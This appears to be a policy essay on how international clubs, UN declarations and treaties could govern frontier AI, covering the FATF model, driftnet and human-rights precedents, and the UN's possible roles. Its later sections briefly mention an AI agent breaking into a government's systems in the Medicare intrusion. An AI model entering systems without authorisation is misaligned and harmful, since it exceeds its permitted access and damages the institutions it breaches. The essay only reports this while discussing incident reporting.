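A frontier AI standard that followed the FATF's path would first need duties precise enough to grade. These could differ by country, with developer states testing their companies' models before release, states with large data centres checking who rents them, and everyone else prosecuting misuse and reporting serious incidents. The FATF is moving towards this kind of distinction. In October 2026 its members agreed to introduce tailored assessments for countries with little capacity, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026). Testing would be the hardest duty to grade, because the results depend heavily on the method.

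The standard would also need companies to enforce it, as banks do for the FATF. Cloud providers are the best candidates, because a few American firms own most of the world's AI compute and rent much of it out. They could charge more, run more checks or refuse service when a customer comes from a country that doesn't police misuse. Banks act on the FATF's list partly because regulators fine them for careless checks, so cloud providers would need a similar duty. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report large training runs that could enable malicious cyber activity, but the Biden administration left office without finalizing the rule.

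Even with such a duty, a list could have modest effects. According to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026), grey-listing alone does not require American banks to apply extra checks to every customer linked to the country. A cloud company that valued its foreign sales might likewise do little in response to a list, and it could not act against models that had already been downloaded.

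Listing would most affect potential safe havens, which depend on other countries for chips and cloud services. That could still be useful, and it is close to the aim of Trager and colleagues' certification scheme. But listing would do little to restrain the developer states. The FATF has never listed the United States, although its 2016 assessment gave the country a failing grade for letting people hide who owns a company. Iran and North Korea have stayed on the FATF blacklist for years because they already had few financial links to lose. China has its own cloud companies and increasingly its own chips, so it could ignore an American list of careless AI countries.

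The United States and China would therefore have to accept duties before a club could credibly ask others to follow. Rivals can belong to the same club. The FATF admitted Russia in 2003 and China in 2007, though it suspended Russia in 2023. But those governments had their own reasons to fight money laundering, whereas rivalry gives the United States and China reasons not to restrain their AI companies.

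Club-made rules can also take years to spread. The Kimberley Process took 32 months from its first meeting to its first certificates. Strong laws on terrorist financing took about 14 years to reach 100 countries after the FATF's first recommendations, even with a binding UN order in place throughout. A frontier AI standard that spread at that pace would arrive after many generations of models. The club that writes it could shorten the wait by offering help and listing countries that fall short from the start. The FATF's present listing system came nine years after its first recommendations on terrorist financing.

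### Whether the UN launders a club's rules

Critics of the sequence can say that UN endorsement disguises rules that rich states wrote for themselves as the will of the world. Some states objected on these lines in 2004. India, for example, said it would not accept outside norms on matters that belonged to its own parliament. Morse raises a milder objection, that a country such as Fiji, with little financial crime, might reasonably ask why it must spend scarce money on laws designed for larger economies.

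The objection is strongest against the Security Council, where 15 states can bind all the others. If the United States and China used a resolution like 1540 to make every country police AI misuse, the other 191 UN members would take on duties while the two main sources of the risk accepted none. Those 191 would also gain some protection, as they do from 1540, but only 13 of them would have had a vote.

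It applies less to the Assembly, where states can say no. The tax votes show that a majority will reject a club's arrangements when it dislikes them enough, and no state had to co-sponsor the 2024 AI resolution. But some may have signed for diplomatic or aid reasons, so a long list of co-sponsors is still weak evidence that those states helped write a rule.

A right to reopen the text would answer the objection better than a vote to endorse it. The FATF has taken small steps in this direction. In June 2026 it launched a group in which the chairs of the regional bodies advise its president, and it continued a scheme that lets Jamaica and Nigeria attend under their own flags. At the same meeting it amended one of its recommendations to include humanitarian exemptions from the Security Council's sanctions, so that rules on terrorist financing would not block aid. The Council had adopted the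 main exemption in December 2022. An AI standard could expire on a set date unless a majority of the states applying it, including those that joined late, votes to renew it. Even if the developer states kept a veto over their own duties, they would have less reason to refuse other states a say over the duties those states take on.

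## Whether universal non-binding declarations change what states do

Standards that a club takes to the General Assembly usually become non-binding declarations, as do most texts that all 193 members write together. A state can ignore these declarations without breaking any law. Universal forums have so far produced nothing stronger on the conduct of AI developers, so their influence on frontier AI depends largely on whether declarations change what states do.

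### How a text without legal force could work

Legislators who need wording for a law can safely copy a declaration that nearly every government has accepted. Campaigners can use the same text as a standard and name the governments or companies that fall short of it. When each state would give something up if it thought the others would too, a declaration can coordinate their expectations. Some declarations become the basis for a treaty, as the UN General Assembly's 1963 declaration on outer space did. A government that wants to punish another can cite a declaration as evidence that it is enforcing a shared rule and not just its own preference.

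It is hard to tell whether any of this happens. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that states tend to sign treaties they already intend to follow, and the same doubt applies to declarations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 states sign a declaration, of which 60 would have complied anyway and five comply because of it. If 10% of non-signatories also comply, the compliance rate is 55 percentage points higher among signatories, but the declaration accounts for only five of those points. When every state has signed, researchers have no non-signatories for comparison. They can compare conduct before and after the declaration, but other things will have changed in the meantime.

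### The Universal Declaration and later constitutions

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in December 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule, so many of the states that later copied the Declaration had no vote on it.

*Getting to Rights* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Simmons, 2013) used a database of the world's constitutions since 1789 to see what drafters took from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The Declaration contains 35 of the 74 rights tracked, while the constitutions in force in 1948 had 18 on average. Nine constitutions written in 1947 averaged 17.6 rights, and six written in 1949 averaged 31.

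Fifteen constitutions are too few to prove much, and rights of nearly every kind became more common after the war. The researchers therefore compared rights instead of countries, asking whether rights in the Declaration spread faster than those its drafters left out. They studied 73 rights across 350 constitutions written after 1948, allowing for how old each right was and how common it already was in 1948. Inclusion in the Declaration made a right about 53% more likely to appear in a constitution. If a right outside the Declaration appeared in 30 of every 100 new constitutions, a similar right inside it would appear in about 46.

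That estimate is probably too high. The rights in the Declaration were already spreading faster than others before 1948, and adjusting for how common each right was in that year doesn't remove this difference in growth. The objection is weaker for rights that no constitution in force in 1948 recognised. One of these is the right to the free development of one's personality, which 22% of later constitutions include. Even there, the Declaration may be only partly responsible, because West Germany's 1949 constitution also includes the right and drafters in several countries used that constitution as a model.

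Governments also don't always deliver the rights their constitutions promise. Elkins and colleagues tested conduct using a binding treaty, the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which turned much of the Declaration into law. Countries that had ratified it put about four more of its 52 rights into their new constitutions than other countries did. Before the treaty existed, the future ratifiers' constitutions were no closer to it than other countries' were, which partly answers the worry that states only sign treaties that match what they already do. Ratification was also associated with a slightly better record on civil liberties, about 0.05 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, beyond any improvement that came through the constitution.

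The evidence for the effect of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is about the wording of constitutions, which is easier to change than what states do. The ban on torture is a reason for caution in crediting the Declaration even with changes in wording. The Declaration prohibited torture in 1948, but only a minority of constitutions did so until the 1980s. Governments adopted a binding convention against torture in 1984, and 137 of the 166 constitutions written after that contain the ban. However, many of those countries had just left communist or military rule and probably had their own reasons to include it.

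### The end of large driftnets

The most impressive change in conduct after an Assembly text concerns driftnet fishing. Large driftnets, up to 30 miles long and almost invisible in the sea, killed whales, dolphins and seabirds along with the catch. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had the main fleets, which mostly fished for squid in the North Pacific. In December 1991 the UN General Assembly (1991) called on governments to halve this fishing by 30 June 1992 and to stop it on the high seas by the end of that year. The resolution passed by consensus and had no provision for enforcement, but all three governments agreed to follow it, even though Taiwan was not a UN member, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Adopts Global Drift-Net Ban* (1991).

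The fleets largely stopped using driftnets, which "all but disappeared from the North Pacific", according to EBSCO. But American officials boarded two Chinese vessels in May 1993 in the first documented breach, and Italian boats used driftnets in the Mediterranean for years afterwards. IISD reports that the Assembly, in a later resolution, welcomed substantial progress but expressed concern about continuing reports of violations.

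In 1989 Japan put forward a draft resolution that competed with an American one, and in 1991 it was still defending its driftnet squid fishery as harmless in a statement that the United Nations circulated to the Assembly's Second Committee. Its position changed at least partly because of pressure from Washington. In August 1991 the US Senate passed a bill that would have required the president to impose economic sanctions on countries that used driftnets, and its targets were Japan, South Korea and Taiwan (Barber, *Further Enforcement Efforts to Curb Driftnet Fishing by South Pacific States*, 1991). American and Japanese negotiators reached a compromise at the UN on 25 November, and Japan's cabinet accepted the moratorium the next day (IELR, *Environmentalists Finally Hook Japan to End the Use of Drift Net Fishing*, 1991). The Assembly didn't vote until 20 December, so the vote can't have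 caused Japan's decision.

The Assembly still gave the American threat international backing. Its first driftnet resolution, in 1989, had recommended a moratorium, and Congress cited it as an agreement among "the nations of the world" in the findings of *16 USC 1826*, the American driftnet law. In the 1991 text, the Assembly encouraged governments to act against driftnets "individually and collectively". The next year Congress authorized officials to impose sanctions on countries that broke the UN ban and to keep their ships out of American ports. A country that complained of bullying would have had to explain why it was breaking a rule it had accepted. The United States also had to compromise at the UN. It had wanted a complete ban by mid-1992 and settled for a 50 percent cut by then, the Bangor Daily News reported.

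Nobody can say whether the threat would have worked without the resolutions. Whaling gives a rough comparison, since it involved the same two governments. Japan agreed in 1984 to a moratorium on commercial whaling, largely because of American economic threats, according to Miyaoka's *State-Society Relations Under Foreign Pressure* (2016). In 1987 it began a research programme that killed some 300 minke whales a year and sold the meat. The whaling rules allowed killing whales for research, and in 1996 President Bill Clinton declined to impose sanctions over the programme. The driftnet resolution had no such exemption, and a ship setting 30 miles of net is easy to identify.

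Universal coverage mattered here too, because a regional rule had shifted the damage elsewhere. After the Assembly acted against driftnets in the South Pacific, many vessels moved to the North Pacific, the Atlantic and the Caribbean. A worldwide rule closed off those waters, though most of its effect required only three fleets to change their practices.

### Formula milk and executions

In 1981 the assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO), where every member state has a vote, adopted a code on marketing breast-milk substitutes by 118 votes to 1, with the United States voting against. Under the code, companies should not advertise infant formula to the public or give mothers free samples. By 2022, 144 of 194 countries had put at least some of the code into law, but only 32 had laws substantially in line with all of it, according to a joint count by the WHO, UNICEF and a campaign network.

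Campaigners used the code to put pressure on Nestlé, the largest seller, which they had been boycotting since 1977. They suspended the boycott in 1984 after the company agreed to follow the code, then resumed it in 1988, saying that Nestlé had not kept its word. The code plainly influenced legislators, since national laws borrow its wording, but it has not ended the marketing of formula to parents. In a WHO survey of 8,500 parents and pregnant women in eight countries, published in 2022, 51% said that formula companies had targeted them with marketing.

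The Assembly's resolutions on the death penalty have had less visible effect. Since 2007 it has regularly asked states that still execute people to stop, with a view to abolition. The first resolution passed by 104 votes to 54, with 29 abstentions, and the one in December 2024 by 130 to 32, with 22 abstentions. After the first vote, 58 governments wrote to the Secretary-General to dissociate themselves from the text.

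The growing majority for the moratorium resolutions doesn't necessarily show that they are persuading governments, because a state may change its vote after it has already changed its law. Zambia, for example, abolished the death penalty in December 2022 and first voted for the moratorium two years later. Amnesty International counted 16 countries that had abolished the penalty for all crimes in 1977, about 90 in 2007 and 113 in 2024, so the rate fell from roughly two and a half countries a year before the first resolution to a little over one a year since. The slowdown doesn't show that the resolutions failed, because fewer countries were left to convert and those were probably more reluctant, but the trend isn't clear evidence that the resolutions worked either. Amnesty recorded 1,518 executions in 2024, the most since 2015. That total excludes China, which keeps its figures secret.

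As a club, the Council of Europe did achieve abolition, by making it a condition of joining in the 1990s. Ukraine joined in 1995 but kept executing prisoners until the Council's parliamentary assembly threatened to shut out its delegation. Ukraine abolished the death penalty in 2000, seven years before the General Assembly's first resolution.

### Goals for everything

The Sustainable Development Goals, which the Assembly adopted by consensus in 2015, are the broadest such declaration, with 17 goals and 169 targets for 2030. Frank Biermann and colleagues reviewed more than 3,000 studies of them in *Scientific evidence on the political impact of the Sustainable Development Goals* (2022). They found that the goals had mainly changed how governments and organisations talk about development, and had rarely led to new laws, new institutions or shifts in funding. Nearly every government has reported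 on its own progress, but each chooses what to include.

The earlier Millennium Development Goals, a shorter list for 2000 to 2015, may have done better. John McArthur and Krista Rasmussen estimated in 2018 that at least 21 million more people were alive by 2015 than if earlier trends had continued. They didn't credit the goals with saving all of these lives. Rich countries were spending heavily on AIDS, malaria and vaccines in the same years, and some of that spending would have happened without any goals. Still, donors had a few numerical targets to focus their money on, which plausibly helped.

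### Whether binding treaties do better

Most of the evidence suggests that binding treaties don't reliably change conduct, so these results don't look poor by comparison. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) searched 24,096 records, found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects, and statistically combined the 82 of higher quality. The studies covered treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea, security, and trade and finance. Only the trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects.

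Hoffman's team also tested four features that negotiators can write into a treaty. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference, but enforcement seemed to help. The team runs the Global Strategy Lab, whose *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* gives financial sanctions and expulsion from a treaty's bodies as examples of enforcement. The Lab concludes that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they include enforcement.

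That advice goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, told Nautilus that the studies covered 53 of the more than 250,000 existing treaties. An average for environmental treaties also hides differences between them, since it combines the Montreal Protocol's success with the failures. Negotiators don't include enforcement clauses at random either, and governments may accept sanctions mostly where they already want the treaty to work.

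Another finding is more favourable to declarations. When treaties did have an effect, it came through what Hoffman calls socialisation, meaning that governments adjust to what others expect of them. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, he writes that studies of the later legal steps found much smaller effects from ratification and none from a treaty's entry into force. If so, declarations may lose less by having no legal force than lawyers tend to assume.

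A non-binding declaration may change what states do more than a binding agreement would. *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments* (1998), by David Victor, Kal Raustiala and Eugene Skolnikoff, used case studies from eight areas of environmental regulation to show that governments often complied with binding agreements because they had promised only what they were sure they could do. Governments were willing to be more ambitious in non-binding texts, and sometimes changed more, even if they missed the target. In 1987, for example, ministers from the countries around the North Sea promised to halve the nutrients and dangerous substances flowing into it by 1995. Most countries came close for phosphorus but fell well short for nitrogen. They later wrote some of what they had learned into a binding convention.

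The North Sea countries were a small group of rich neighbours who met every few years to compare results. That kind of review is harder in a universal forum, but the UN has managed it for chemicals. From 1989, UN bodies ran a voluntary scheme that let countries refuse imports of pesticides and industrial chemicals that other governments had banned. Officials learned to run it by trial and error, and governments turned it into a treaty in 1998.

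### What the successful cases had in common

| Declaration | Could outsiders see a breach? | Who had to change? | Who imposed a cost? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration, 1948 | Easily in a constitution, less so in prisons | Every government | Nobody consistently | Wider adoption of its rights in constitutions; effect on conduct uncertain |
| Formula code, 1981 | Yes, advertisements are public | Companies and regulators nearly everywhere | Boycotters, and courts in some countries | Laws in 144 countries, mostly partial |
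| Driftnets, 1991 | Yes | Mainly three fleets | The United States | Nearly all the fishing stopped within about a year |
| Death penalty, from 2007 | Usually, but not in China | About 15 countries that carry out executions | Nobody outside Europe | Larger majorities, no clear effect on executions |
| Development Goals, 2015 | Only through statistics, often years late | Every government | Nobody | New vocabulary, few new laws or budgets |

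Driftnet fishing is the only profitable practice in the table that stopped quickly. It was easy to see, few fleets had to give it up, and a powerful government was ready to penalize those that continued. The death penalty is the closest case on the first two points but differs on the third, which suggests that readiness to penalize matters a great deal. Five cases are too few to prove this, and driftnet fishing was also a small business for Japan, whereas governments that execute prisoners often regard the penalty as central to public order.

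A declaration seems able to work without any of these conditions when compliance requires little of states. Constitution-writers copied the Universal Declaration of Human Rights because they needed respectable wording. A declaration on AI could similarly give legislators definitions for laws they already want to pass.

### What the AI texts ask for

The AI declarations adopted so far resemble the Development Goals more than the driftnet moratorium. In the American-led resolution of March 2024, governments asked one another to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law, but did not name any such systems. The rules that summit participants and companies have promised to follow are no easier to check.

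UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics is more specific in places. The organisation's members agreed that governments should not use AI for mass surveillance or for social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour. China accepted the text and still has one of the world's largest networks of surveillance cameras. The EU has banned most social scoring, but the European Commission proposed that ban in April 2021, seven months before UNESCO's members adopted the recommendation. The United States was not then a member of UNESCO.

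Since UNESCO adopted its recommendation on AI ethics, dozens of governments have used its questionnaire to find gaps in their AI laws and institutions. Those that volunteered were probably already planning to regulate AI, so comparing them with the rest would overstate UNESCO's influence. A better test would copy the one Elkins and colleagues applied to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Researchers could list the practices the recommendation condemns and similar ones it leaves out, then check whether national laws ban the condemned practices more often. The result would still be evidence about laws rather than about frontier developers.

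### Frontier AI against the driftnet case

Frontier AI looks promising on the number of actors, because only a handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, would have to change what they do. That number will grow as training gets cheaper.

Breaches would be harder to see. A company can't easily hide the data centre it uses for a very large training run, but an outsider can't tell from the building whether the computers inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. It is even harder to establish whether a company tested a model properly before release. Publishing a model's weights is the exception because anyone can see it, but by then it can't be undone.

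The largest difference from the driftnet case is who could apply economic pressure. The United States could threaten Japan because Japan needed American customers and ports more than it needed squid. But the United States is itself the leading producer of frontier AI, and it has rejected outside control. The EU is the most likely substitute. It can already fine developers that sell there, and an Assembly declaration would help it argue that it was enforcing a common standard instead of protecting its own companies. Washington would probably fight such measures, as it fought the global minimum tax. The United States could also use a declaration against smaller states or Chinese companies, much as it used the driftnet resolutions, while its own developers carried on as before.

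A duty to warn a foreign government when a company's AI agent has broken into that government's systems would fit the driftnet pattern better than a limit on training. Giving a warning is a definite act, and only a few companies are likely to have to give one at present. A government that learns of a breach late can also hold hearings or restrict the company's sales, as Australia could after the Medicare intrusion. But if the company keeps quiet, the government may never learn of the breach.

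## What the UN can realistically do about frontier AI risk

People would like the UN to assess the science of frontier AI, warn governments about incidents, bring governments together, set norms, help poorer states supervise AI, verify limits on development and respond to emergencies. Whether it can do each job depends on who has to take part, how quickly decisions must be made, and whether the United States and China accept the UN in that role.

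### What governments and companies want

France held the Security Council's presidency in September 2026 and invited the heads of AI companies to a meeting on the 23rd. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that dialogue there "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance" (News, *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence*, 2026). He said American legislators would regulate AI for Americans and other governments should do the same for their own people. He has a point about accountability, since voters can remove a legislator but not a foreign delegate. But national laws are weak against harm that starts abroad, because Australia's parliament, for example, can't send inspectors to San Francisco.

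The American position leaves some room for the UN. Kratsios thought governments could share best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He objected to control, which is only part of what the UN might do.

China wants the UN to be at the centre of AI governance. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, accused unnamed major powers of a "quest for digital hegemony", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. In October, representatives from 97 countries and international organisations met in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing, and issued a ten-point vision of global governance. People's Daily Online's *2026全球治理论坛（雄安）发布《论坛愿景文件》* (2026) gives the full text. Point seven calls for the UN to be the core platform for governing AI, with every country taking part as an equal, and for open-source cooperation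 and human control. The participants included academics and businesspeople, so the text does not commit any government. It contains nothing on testing models, limiting compute or reporting incidents, so Chinese developers lose nothing if their government supports it.

Russia's position is closer to Washington's than its sponsorship of the November draft suggests. Its delegate told the Council that each state should decide its own controls on AI, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. France asked for common rules within the UN. The EU has been more cautious. In Geneva its representative asked for independent science that governments could trust as a starting point, and warned them not to compete by loosening their rules, Tanner and colleagues report. The EU already has its own AI law, and in November it opposed the Russian draft. Britain plans to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency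 in 2027, which would return the subject to a forum with limited membership.

The companies asked for more international cooperation than the American government did. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for global cooperation earlier that month in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He asked the Council for narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to evaluate frontier models and international reporting of serious incidents. OpenAI's Sam Altman also wanted common standards and rapid incident reports, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Both companies have an interest in standards that bind their rivals, but they would also have to disclose their own failures.

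### Two scientific reports

The UN's scientific panel is one of two international assessments of AI that governments have set up. The other is the International AI Safety Report, which came out of the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

| | UN scientific panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | General Assembly resolution of August 2025: opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI | Bletchley summit of November 2023: capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to manage them |
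| Selection | 40 experts from over 2,600 candidates; the Secretary-General proposed them and the Assembly appointed them | Britain chose the chair; over 100 experts contribute; about 30 governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominate advisers |
| Government influence on the text | Governments do not approve it | Nominated advisers comment on drafts; the writers decide |
| Frontier content | Part of a report on seven subject areas | Nearly all of it |
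| Speed | Preliminary report under five months after the experts' appointment, then one a year and shorter briefs | Interim report after six months, full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, two updates in between |

The Safety Report covers frontier AI risk better than the UN panel does. If the panel divided its 40 members evenly among its seven areas, each area would have fewer than six, and security shares an area with computer systems and the environment. The panel has announced briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, but none on loss of control. It has still given governments some of the evidence they need. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can do was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind.

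The UN panel has the fairer selection process. Its members come from all five of the UN's regional groups, and the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. That may help with governments that distrust a report whose secretariat sits in a British government institute. Bengio told UN News that he wants more governments to understand how AI might develop (*Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'*, Global Issues, 2026). But a fair selection doesn't settle every doubt about independence. In July, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the preliminary report had not established it.

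The panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they feared that this would politicise the evidence. Their caution did not win over the United States, which had already voted against the experts' appointment. The United States also declined to back the 2026 edition of the report supported by a smaller club of countries, after backing the 2025 edition, Bengio confirmed to TIME. As with the Paris declaration, universal membership can't be the main reason for the American objections.

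Specialists at the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw the two reports converging on a set of issues, including biosecurity. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the reports share a chair and draw on much of the same research. Neither group can make a company hand over a model or its internal test results. The UN panel could save effort by relying on the Safety Report for frontier AI and concentrating on getting the findings to states outside the clubs. Assessment is the UN's strongest task. It needs competent experts and a yearly schedule with occasional updates, and the United States can't prevent it by objecting.

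### Meetings and norms

The UN can also convene meetings, because participants only have to agree to attend. The Security Council can meet at short notice, and its September meeting was attended by Kratsios, who ranks well above the American official at the Geneva Dialogue. But the Council has only 15 members, while the Dialogue includes every member state but meets for only two days a year.

Camelli and de Mooij's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (January 2026) proposes that the Dialogue produce a roadmap by its second session. Governments would negotiate a single framework with six annexes. The annex on evaluating frontier AI would set out shared risk categories, common tests, disclosure thresholds and minimum transparency requirements. Other annexes would cover access to computing power, public-sector AI and the reliability of information.

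Such a package gives developing countries a reason to support frontier testing by offering them access to technology in return. But a dispute over access could then hold up the testing rules. Camelli and de Mooij cite pandemic preparedness as a field that advanced once governments combined scattered initiatives in one agreement with annexes. Yet governments cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement until they adopt its unfinished annex. The Dialogue has no mandate to negotiate, as Camelli and de Mooij acknowledge, so the Assembly would have to authorise talks separately.

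By September, de Mooij's assessment for the Center on International Cooperation was more modest. He urged governments to use the months before May 2027 to prepare the second session, and he singled out one theme from the Geneva summary, protecting children. Child protection is a sensible choice for a universal forum because most governments agree on it, but it has little to do with frontier AI risk.

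A narrow ban of the kind Amodei suggested has a better chance than a framework. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to develop biological weapons by any method, so a declaration that this includes AI would add no new obligations. In September 2025, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Adding duties for companies, such as testing whether a model helps people make pathogens, would be harder. A norm that limits training would need the support of both developer states, and the United States has refused.

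### Help for states without regulators

Capacity-building faces the least opposition. Kratsios told the Council that countries need "sovereign infrastructure and domestic capacity". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said in October that every country should gain the basic ability to develop AI independently, according to the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. The work can take years and needs only a donor and a willing recipient.

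Funding for AI capacity building reduces frontier risk only if it pays for people who can investigate an incident or supervise a company. Washington and Beijing would probably rather spread their own technology than fund this. Tanner and colleagues report that several specialists thought China had delivered its help more through open-source models than through diplomatic commitments. Open models are useful to poor countries, but nobody can withdraw one that turns out to be dangerous. The UN could pay to train investigators and offer the training to governments that don't want to choose between American and Chinese suppliers.

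### Warnings, inspections and emergencies

Incident notification is the one urgent task that clearly benefits from universal membership, because an AI agent can break into systems in any country. Developer states or their companies would have to send warnings within hours or days, and every state would need someone to receive them. Since 2024 the UN has kept a directory of officials whom governments can contact about serious cyberattacks, and more than 100 states have joined. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach by emailing a public address for security tips, and a similar directory for AI would have given it a better contact.

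Governments would first have to agree on what counts as an incident, as Bengio asked them to do at the Council. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports that the number of AI incidents in an OECD database rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. If that is a yearly count, it is more than 20 a day. Most concern digital security, privacy, transparency and similar problems, and nobody could treat them all as alarms. An AI agent's unauthorised entry into a government's systems would be a much narrower trigger. The United States and China have announced their own channel for incidents, so they accept the idea at least between themselves. A contact list doesn't control anyone's AI, so it is harder for Washington to call it global governance.

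The UN cannot realistically verify limits on frontier AI yet, because governments have not agreed on any and inspections would need American and Chinese consent. Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, reports that a September 2026 declaration led by Finland and Norway raised the possibility of a body modelled on the IAEA. Mills says 22 countries supported it, but the United States, China and Britain did not sign. The article garbles another figure, so these details may also be wrong.

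The IAEA is also an awkward model, because an AI agency built the same way could end up inspecting every country except the United States and China. The IAEA began work in 1957, but most states accepted inspections of all their nuclear material only under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. That treaty does not require the five nuclear powers it recognises to accept the same inspections.

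Emergency response needs decisions within hours. In November a Microsoft executive told the Security Council that the median time from the discovery of a security weakness to a working attack was now under 24 hours, EconoTimes reports. The Council could call a meeting that fast, but any permanent member could veto a resolution. National cyber teams and the affected companies are better placed to act. China has asked for emergency response mechanisms but has given little detail so far.

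An engineered pathogen would be different because governments already have a universal system for outbreaks. Under the WHO's health regulations, a state must notify the organisation within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international emergency. A universal body can therefore handle urgent information if members agree on the procedure beforehand. But the United States left the WHO in January 2026.

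| Task | Who must take part | Speed needed | UN | Clubs | United States and China together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Independent experts | Yearly, with updates | Works now, despite US objections | Works now, with more on frontier AI | Not essential |
| Convening | As many states as possible | Yearly | Works now; both attend | Works for invited states | Works for the two |
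| Setting norms | Both developer states, for limits on training | One or two years | Narrow bans at most | Voluntary codes | Essential for limits; none published |
| Building capacity | Donors and recipients | Years | Possible if donors pay; both accept it | Possible for partners | Each helps others separately |
| Incident notification | Developer states to send warnings, every state to receive them | Hours or days | Good place for a contact list; US position unclear | Can agree definitions | Channel announced, terms unclear |
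| Verifying limits | Both developer states and chip suppliers | Days | Not now; the US rejects it | Can develop test methods | Has to agree on limits first |
| Emergency response | Affected states, companies and cyber teams | Hours | Outbreaks, through the WHO | Suited to cooperation between cyber teams | Can stop an accident from becoming a conflict |

### One body or several

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's report proposes a UN-centred system, partly to overcome fragmentation in AI governance. Its contributors include people from Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese developer MiniMax, but nobody from an American frontier developer. Camelli and de Mooij, who also worry about fragmentation, count 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide and suggest comparing a council, an inter-agency mechanism and an observatory as ways to coordinate them.

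Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment argued in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the world is unlikely to get a single AI institution and should plan for several overlapping ones. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp wrote that a central body can save poor countries the cost of following many forums and make it harder for states to seek out the forum with the weakest rules, but may be slow and hard to reform. They thought a well-designed central body could be worth having, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation.

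The American refusal makes the choice easier for now, because a central authority without the United States would lack power over most frontier developers, while separate bodies can start on the tasks they are able to do. Those bodies would still need common definitions, or a breach that counts as an incident in one forum might not count in another. One specialist at the July discussion compared the UN's most plausible role to conducting an orchestra, coordinating existing institutions instead of creating new frameworks. The UN could do this for incident definitions, but it can't make the United States take part.

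### Money, leadership and American withdrawals

Even the tasks that suit the UN cost money. The General Assembly cut the regular budget for 2026 by about 15%, to $3.45 billion, and eliminated nearly 3,000 posts. Members owed a record $1.57 billion at the end of 2025, and the United States owed most of it. In January António Guterres warned governments that the UN's cash could run out by July. The UN has kept working, but it cannot promise a large AI programme. The Assembly gave the Dialogue no new regular funding, so the Dialogue relies on voluntary contributions and help from existing bodies.

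The change of Secretary-General adds uncertainty. Guterres set up the Advisory Body that recommended the panel and the Dialogue, and he has campaigned for AI rules. His successor takes office on 1 January 2027 and may care less about AI than he does. The Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation, which any permanent member can veto, so nobody can win the post against firm American or Chinese opposition. The successor will probably also propose the panel's next members, because the current members serve three-year terms.

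In January 2026 Trump ordered his government to leave 66 international bodies, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, an obvious model for the AI panel. The United States is also due to leave UNESCO at the end of December. But it has stayed in the IAEA and the ITU, which suggests it still accepts technical bodies when they are useful to it. An incident contact list might be safer in such a body than in a new AI office, which Washington could easily present as the start of global control.

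A shortage of money would hurt capacity-building most, and scientific assessment and a contact list least, because those two need few staff. It could also weaken the Dialogue. Every state will have a seat in New York in May 2027, but Zambia's complaint in November suggested that poorer states may lack the money to attend.
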